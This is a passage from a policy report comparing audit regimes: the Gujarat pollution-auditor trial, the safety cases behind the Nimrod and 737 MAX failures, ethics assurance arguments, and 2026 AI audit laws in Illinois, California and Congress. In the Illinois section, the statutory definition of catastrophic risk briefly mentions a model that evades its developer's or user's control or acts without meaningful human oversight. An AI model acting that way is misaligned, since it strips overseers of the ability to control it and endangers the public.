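About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

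The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They tested the four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because without backchecks an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without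 random assignment a reputation for leniency would still win business. The trial lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### What the trial can show about AI

There is strong evidence from Gujarat that auditors who mislead regulators for a client can report much more honestly when the client no longer controls their pay. The same pressures exist wherever an AI company hires its auditor. But the backchecks in Gujarat worked because a chimney emits a certain amount of dust regardless of who measures it, and the law limits how much it can emit.

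Some AI audits come close to this. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same data and catch errors like the impossible ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York. In one way this would be easier than checking a chimney, because pollution changes from day to day, while a company can preserve the exact version of a model and its test data. A second auditor could also check factual entries in an audit trail, such as whether Maria Lindqvist's team repeated its fairness test in June.

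AstraZeneca's promise to treat people "fairly and equitably" has no such true value. If two auditors disagreed about whether the company had kept it, a regulator could not conclude that either was lying. Even with a written health code, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply it, according to a study cited in *Outsider Oversight*. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent in a randomised trial. But if a regulator paid ethics auditors for accuracy without first settling how to measure compliance, it would reward them for guessing the backchecker's opinion.

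The effect on pollution also depended on penalties. New York's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a more honest auditor there might change only the published figure. A company that volunteers for an ethics-based audit can also withdraw if it is assigned a strict auditor, whereas a plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure.

### Other conflicts of interest and the five design features

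*Outsider Oversight* collects evidence from other fields, much of which agrees with the Gujarat result. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. Emissions testing stations with more opportunity to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. Financial auditors do worse work for clients who have signalled that they may buy other services later, which is the conflict of interest people suspected at Enron. However, a study of expert reports on company takeovers found that the chance to sell other services did not reduce the reports' quality.

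Auditors' familiarity with a client is a separate problem. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, and that better-trained teams detected significantly more violations. Rotating the lead partner, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, seems to help only a little. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner arrived, perhaps because the new partner reviewed the accounts afresh.

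The paper groups the choices that a designer of an audit system has to make under five features. They make it easier to compare financial audits with New York's hiring audits:

| Feature | US financial audits | New York hiring audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target and scope | The law covers public companies | Each employer judges whether the law covers its software |
| Auditor independence | The company pays, but the law limits consulting and requires partner rotation | The employer chooses and pays an auditor with no financial stake in it |
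| Access and legal protection | Auditors see the company's books and records | Auditors negotiate access and may never see the vendor's code |
| Professional standards | Registered firms follow set standards and face inspection | The city fixes the calculation but leaves much of the evidence to the auditor |
| Action after the audit | Investors can read the opinion, and regulators can act on it | Employers post a summary, but there is no minimum ratio |

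These features may only work together. Full access does little for the public if the auditor is afraid to report what they find. *Outsider Oversight* warns that when the client picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards, a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. AstraZeneca's audit had most of these characteristics.

The paper recommends an oversight board for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB. It also recommends that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. The Gujarat trial supports the second recommendation more strongly than the PCAOB's record supports the first. An oversight board can punish careless auditors afterwards, but random assignment removes much of an auditor's reason to please the client.

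### Expertise and access

Companies reasonably reply that auditors do worse work when they don't know the client. A firm that has worked with a bank for years knows where the bank keeps its data and which of its models cause trouble, which a newly assigned auditor might spend months finding out. *Outsider Oversight* accepts that audit quality improves with knowledge of the client, and that an auditor might need a long time to understand even the data behind housing adverts on a large platform.

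This is a good argument against changing auditors every year, but not for letting the client choose them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn, as in finance. A regulator could assign an AI auditor for one non-renewable term of, say, four years. The auditor would have time to learn the systems and could not win another term by being lenient. The supplier audits suggest some leniency would still develop as people got to know each other, so a regulator might have a second team check part of the work.

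Access is a weaker reason to let clients choose their auditors, because a chosen auditor sees what the client decides to show. An analysis of the accounting firm PwC's monitoring work found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. A law can give an assigned auditor better access. Every third-party scheme that *Outsider Oversight* surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. A company also need not hand over its code to everyone who tests its product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, tests facial recognition software through an interface that keeps the model private.

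The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Traditional auditing firms are already moving into the audits of online platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act requires and the UK's Online Safety Act provides for. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that these firms' standard procedures, subcontractors and tight timelines could dilute more ambitious methods of testing algorithms. The firms also sell many other services, so a regulator that assigned auditors from this pool would still have to find out what else each firm was selling to the company it audited, and stop it from selling more.

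## Safety-critical engineering: when the file is complete and the aircraft is unsafe

Financial auditors mostly check records of past events. Engineers who design aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have to show that a system will be safe before it can hurt anyone, and they keep records for this purpose much like the audit trails that supporters want for AI. Such records did not prevent the crashes of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod in 2006 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and official investigators have explained why in detail.

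### From a hazard to a test

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Engineers list the hazards they can think of, write a requirement meant to prevent or limit each one, and test whether the finished system meets it. Traceability means that a reader can follow these links in either direction. A company that builds automatic train doors might have this record halfway through a project:

| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
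|---|---|---|
| A door closes on a passenger's arm | The door reopens if it meets a force above 150 newtons | 500 closures on a force gauge, all passed |
| The train leaves with a door open | The motors get no power until every door has locked | None yet |
| Ice stops a door from locking | None yet | None yet |

A manager can see the gaps in the second and third lines without knowing much about doors.

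Traceability also helps when a design changes. If the company fits a stronger motor so that the doors close faster, an engineer can follow the link from the motor to the first requirement and see that all 500 closures used the old motor and must be repeated. Under the procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, staff close a hazard that no longer applies but never delete it, so a later reader can find out what happened to it.

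The links cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The door could also meet its requirement every time even if a force of 150 newtons were enough to injure a child.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the company itself has to work out whether the doors are safe, instead of handing a regulator all these records and leaving the regulator to do it. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Kelly (2003), a safety engineer at the University of York, describes how European regulators moved from prescribing precautions to making companies argue that their systems were safe enough. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since 1992, after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people.

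The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the body that regulates British military aircraft, contains a small example. The main claim is that the crew are competent for a defined task. The argument divides it into smaller claims, two of which look roughly like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew are qualified | They have passed an approved course taught by competent instructors | Approval of the course; instructors' certificates; course reports |
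| The crew are in practice | Before each flight, someone compares their recent flying with a set minimum | The written minimum; logbooks; proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month |

A safety case differs from a folder of documents because it includes the middle column, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. The last item of evidence is easy to overlook, but a logbook is useful only if people keep it up to date, so the manual also calls for proof that someone checks. The invented bank's policy on fairness tests would need the same kind of proof.

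### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. They turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet, as Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. All 14 people on board died.

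Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the accident for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced it to three design decisions. Around 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air through a bay near the fuel tanks. Around 1979, its successor added a cooling system fed by the same hot air, and around 1989 it made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, this could have happened without any part of the aircraft breaking, since the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

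Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, which by then was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases for the Nimrod, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the passages of the review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

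BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated how serious they were. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. According to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's report, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression at meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

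The customer could have found out by reading the reports, but the Ministry's project team did not read them carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision. The team later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and approved the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

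The parts that BAE Systems had completed also contained mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that bear on the fire:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in this zone | The zone had no such system |
| The hot-air duct is in use only when the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler | Some parts had gaps, worn insulation or none |
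| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 alone |

Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the second line, and any mechanic could have corrected the fourth. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew the safety case existed. Only one terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People believed they were documenting what they already knew, so the task became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". BAE Systems responded that the accident's cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn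 from the report.

This was box-ticking with fatal consequences, but it does not show that the record was useless. Anyone who read the reports could see that the work on H73 was unfinished. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The record also helped him identify eight managers and engineers across the three organisations who bore primary responsibility for the safety case's failures. Supporters of ethics-based auditing expect a good record both to prevent harm and to help assign responsibility for it, but this one only helped assign responsibility.

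### Recommendations for better safety cases

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he called safety cases "invaluable" and repeated the six that concern them:

- The Ministry should keep safety cases but slim them down, with one concise case and one risk register for each type of aircraft throughout its life.
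- It should call them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- The regulator and the armed services should write and maintain them in-house instead of outsourcing them to industry.
- The people who fly and repair the aircraft should have a major role.
- A risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.
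- The definition should be "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Writing an argument and checking it are different jobs, so the third recommendation is compatible with the evidence from finance and Gujarat, where auditors did better work when they depended less on the organisation they were checking. The people who run a system know things that a consultant will miss, such as when the crew uses a duct, but an outsider is better placed to challenge what they write. QinetiQ was outside BAE Systems and the Ministry, but it didn't do the checking.

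Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of safety cases tended to look at process and ignore substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar criticism earlier, at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. The same criticism could also apply to AstraZeneca's auditors, who tested no AI system.

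In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how the government was carrying out the recommendations, including the creation of a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new authority's manual still uses the term "safety case" and defines one as an argument that an aircraft is safe. It also reports that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to a claim.

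### The 737 MAX: a change after the assessment

The Nimrod's safety case already contained its main errors when the Ministry accepted it. Boeing assessed the hazards of one version of a flight-control function for the 737 MAX, then installed a much more powerful version.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the first version worked at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

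Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a design needs. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor. The "major" rating allowed Boeing to design MCAS to read the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air from one sensor at a time.

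The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that such a fault would set off.

In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. On each flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

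The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, to review its certification of the aircraft. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel reported that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also found that Boeing, like the train company, had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed.

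The FAA might have noticed the problem, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also cited "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing this work. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change to MCAS, but some of its main certification engineers, who needed that information, said they had not.

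Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They also found that Boeing had withheld from the FAA a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the condition "catastrophic". Only one party's staff wrote the report, but the international panel had already reached similar conclusions about delegation.

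Boeing and the FAA both told the committee that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as a criticism of the regulations, since two compliant aircraft had crashed less than five months apart.

Before the MAX flew again, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event. The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft lists the original software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

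AI companies change their products far more often than aircraft makers do. At the bank, Maria Lindqvist's signature on 14 March covered one version of the loan model. If the team retrained the model in May without repeating the fairness test, the March entry would still be accurate, but it would describe a model the bank no longer used. An audit trail should therefore link each test result to a model version, and someone should be responsible for deciding which changes make an old result invalid.

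### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that they invite confirmation bias. This is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give it too much weight. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson would instead have engineers look for ways the system could become unsafe and design against them.

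In *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. She cites the Nimrod as an example. Her description of how people behaved is fair, but Haddon-Cave faulted the careless work done on the Nimrod's safety case and wanted to keep the method. He did share her worry about the direction of the argument, complaining that people writing safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He also warned that the diagrams in many safety cases, some of them yards long, can dazzle people.

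Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, defended safety cases on a safety engineers' mailing list in 2014. He asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers to whom civil aviation authorities delegate their checks did not suffer badly from it. Those engineers mostly worked without safety cases. Another reply to Leveson on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. Its author had seen no systematic bias.

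Five years later, the 737 MAX investigations partly answered Ladkin's question. Delegated engineers had worked under pressure, and Boeing had relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots even though it had no British-style safety case. This weakens his example but supports his larger point, because abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias.

Other defenders accept more of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the worry about confirmation bias credible, though they think some other criticisms are mistaken. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a method in which engineers, while they can still change the design, look for ways the system may be unsafe. Some engineers also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and must answer each one before relying on the claim.

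An ethics-based audit has the same weakness if a company asks its staff to show that a product follows its principles. Raji and colleagues partly avoided this by starting from possible failures.

### Evidence that safety cases work

Regulators have required safety cases for decades, but there is little evidence that they work. Nobody appears to have compared accident rates in similar organisations with and without them. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because governments usually introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and other rules. Habli and colleagues still list basic questions for research, including which needs safety cases meet, how they meet them and how to measure their success.

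*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found safety cases helpful for communicating safety arguments and managing safety problems across disciplines, but complained of poor software tools, a poor fit with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews cannot establish whether safety cases prevent accidents.

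Methods for quantifying the strength of an argument have even less support. Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, reviewed them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give practitioners trustworthy results. The inventors usually offered one example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer. A company that claimed to be "94% confident" that its software was fair would have no better evidence for that figure.

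The argument for safety cases therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on judgements like Haddon-Cave's that a good one would have saved XV230. He had studied the aircraft for two years, but unlike the people who wrote its safety case, he knew what had caused the fire. His judgement is still persuasive, because they had already listed the hazard.

### Safety cases for ethics

Several researchers have tried to build the same kind of argument for ethical claims. In *Ethical Assurance* (2022), Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the UK's Alan Turing Institute propose that a team start with an ethical goal such as fairness. Throughout design, development and use, the team breaks the goal down into claims about the system and about how people ran the project, and links each claim to evidence. A single argument can therefore include the results of technical and process audits, with an explanation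 of how each supports the goal. Burr and Leslie also want the work to make teams reflect on their choices and discuss them with the people affected.

Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York developed a more specific template in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023). Justice is the top principle, so the main claim is that a system's benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone it affects. Supporting arguments cover each of these, and transparency helps people check those arguments.

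This structure makes it harder to hide one group's losses in an average. To satisfy the main claim, a company has to consider who receives the benefits and who bears the risks, not just whether total benefits exceed total risks.

Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city centre. Suppose the operator claims that the service does not unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. It might support the claim like this, with figures invented for the example:

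| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers can end a ride when they choose | 200 trial stops, each completed at a safe place within 60 seconds | A stop that takes longer |
| Passengers know when staff can watch them | A survey in which 90% answer correctly | A result below a limit set in advance |
| Pedestrians do not face a risk they have had no say in | A public consultation and a vote by the city council | Unclear |

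The first claim works like the requirement for train doors, and a slow stop fails the test. The second works the same way once somebody has chosen a limit, although a company could write easy questions. The third is different because two reasonable people could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about whether the claim is true. A council vote gives the service some legitimacy, but a pedestrian who objected to it still has to cross the road in front of the taxis.

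Fairness claims can also be tested, and the bank's first loan model failed its test. But that test depended on a definition of fairness that the bank had chosen. Engineers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but people already agree that an aircraft fire is a bad outcome.

For AI audits, an equivalent to a crash is even harder to find than one to a failed test. The loss of XV230 was obvious to people who had never heard of hazard H73, and it led to an inquiry with access to the company's files. Unfair lending is harder to notice because each refused applicant sees one refusal, and only someone with data on thousands of applicants can see the pattern. The closest equivalents to a crash are a court judgment for discrimination and an upheld complaint, but somebody has to suspect the problem first. In New York, rejected applicants often could not tell whether software had scored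 them.

People may also adapt to a restriction on their autonomy and stop complaining. The lack of complaints would then be misleading evidence that their autonomy is respected, just as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying was misleading evidence that the aircraft was safe.

An organisation making an ethics case therefore has to create a substitute for the crash in advance. The bank could commit to reopening its fairness claim if the gap exceeded five points in any quarter, if applications from people under 30 fell by a fifth, or if an ombudsman upheld a set number of complaints. It should also decide who outside the lending team will see those figures. No figure can settle the matter of the pedestrians, but the operator can record who made the judgement, whom they consulted and when they must make it again.

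### What machine-learning practitioners made of safety methods

There is little evidence of how well either ethics template works in practice. Porter and colleagues' taxi service is hypothetical, and Burr and Leslie describe a method but don't test it on a company's product. There is slightly more evidence on the hazard analysis that should come before such an argument.

In interviews for their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners for their reactions to failure modes and effects analysis, which also features in Google's internal audit framework, and to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work. Analysts using STPA draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each instruction could cause harm. A needed instruction might be missing, or an instruction might be wrong, come too early or too late, or stop too soon.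 Analysts also look for missing feedback, such as the news about MCAS that did not reach the FAA's certification engineers.

Practitioners were open to such methods, but the interviews pointed to serious difficulties in fitting them into the machine-learning industry's fast pace. A team that releases a new model every few weeks has little time for an analysis designed for aircraft, and would have to work out after each release which parts of the old analysis still applied.

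Rismani and colleagues' later trial on an image generator found plausible failures in a modest number of hours. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then used STPA on three kinds of AI, from a simple statistical model to a generative one. They found that the main steps carried over with a few adaptations and wrote a guide for other analysts. In both studies the researchers did the analysis themselves, so neither can show whether a product team with a launch date would do it as carefully, or delay the launch because of what it found.

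## The audit laws of 2026 for AI developers

Outside audits give a product team with a launch date more reason to finish its safety analysis. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California passed two laws about AI auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill for national audits. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, voluntarily gave outside evaluators access to their work.

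These laws concern safety, not ethics in general. An auditor under the Illinois law has no reason to ask whether a model treats loan applicants fairly or respects their privacy. But the work resembles an ethics-based audit, because the developer writes its own commitments and the auditor checks whether the developer has kept them.

### Who the Illinois law covers

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It became law on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's guide *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law largely follows earlier ones in California and New York, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

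The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act would cover the invented bank, however large, only if the bank trained such a model itself.

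The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
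- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that wrongly turned down 100,000 loan applicants would not meet this definition.

### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it decides whether to release a model, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments.

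The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Each year the developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with these requirements. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether the company has put senior people in charge of the work and given them enough power to do it.

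The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could read the company's test results, interview the staff who produced them and confirm that managers discussed them before the release, without repeating any of the tests. The Illinois audit is therefore mainly a process audit, like AstraZeneca's, though an auditor who doubted the results could ask for more.

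### A baseline that the developer writes

Each developer sets its own thresholds. Suppose two companies have each built a model that raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 25%. In its framework, the first company promises not to release any model that raises the share by more than ten percentage points, while the second promises to "take such results into account". If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

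The first company has broken its framework, and the auditor must report a material deviation. The second has complied as long as somebody considered the results. The public would face the same danger from both models, but only the company with the stricter promise would get a bad report. It could also be fined, because the Act penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The Act does not penalise a developer for writing a weak framework, provided it covers the ten matters.

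The first company could also raise its limit to 20 points the day before the release. It would then have 30 days under the Act to publish the new framework and a justification, so outsiders might learn of the change only after the model was in use.

AstraZeneca's auditors had the same problem with a promise to "endeavour" to use inclusive datasets. But developers must publish their thresholds, so outsiders can compare them and ask why one company's limit is twice another's. A compliance check can also catch serious failures even when the baseline is weak. Anyone who had compared the Nimrod's safety case with the procedure for completing it would have seen that the safety case was unfinished.

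### Independence and publication

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again next year. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically. It also does not explicitly ban auditors from selling consulting services to the developers they audit, as the rules adopted for financial auditors after Enron do. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. In Illinois,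 developers still choose and pay their auditors.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

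This is much more than AstraZeneca published, and more than the summary statistics that New York City's hiring law requires. The weak point is that the state may see no more than the public does. Officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. (The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain an unredacted copy sometimes, because another clause exempts any such copy from freedom of information requests.) If a developer removed an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret, officials might have trouble finding out.

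Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer would probably worry more about a public report of a material deviation than about the fine.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September 2026 that deal with the auditors. Neither requires an AI developer to have an audit.

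The first law creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it assesses. Companies may pay an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on its findings.

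The agency must also convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups are a little like the standards boards that Manheim and colleagues wanted, but they also warned that industry-led standards lack credibility. The groups' credibility will depend largely on how many seats the companies get.

The second law sets up a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit like AstraZeneca's, which measured the company against its own voluntary principles, would probably fall outside the definition. An audit of a Californian bank's controls against illegal discrimination might fall within it, even though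 the bank is not a frontier developer.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work. If a firm designed a bank's procedure for testing bias, for example, it could not then audit that procedure. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the audited work as an employee of the client. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore give it a favourable report and apply for a job once the audit ends.

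The most useful rule for preventing audit-washing requires the auditor to list in the report anything within the scope that nobody assessed, and any material gaps in the evidence or in the access the company allowed. Under this rule, HireVue's consultants would have had to record any such gaps within the agreed scope. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

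Registration proves little about an auditor's competence. Auditors supply contact details, any qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures, but the agency does not examine them. The agency must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must also put their registration number on every advertisement, and some customers will mistake it for an endorsement. The register may be more useful for handling complaints, since the agency can investigate them and remove an auditor.

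Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following those of their own profession. This makes it easy for the large accounting firms to enter AI auditing. Their professional rules are stricter than most AI auditors are used to, though accountants wrote them for financial records.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day. The bill had not become law by mid-September.

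The duties increase with a company's size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels, with money counted over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit |
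| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The annual audit is much like the one in Illinois, except that a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A company that promised only to take test results into account might therefore have to make a firmer commitment.

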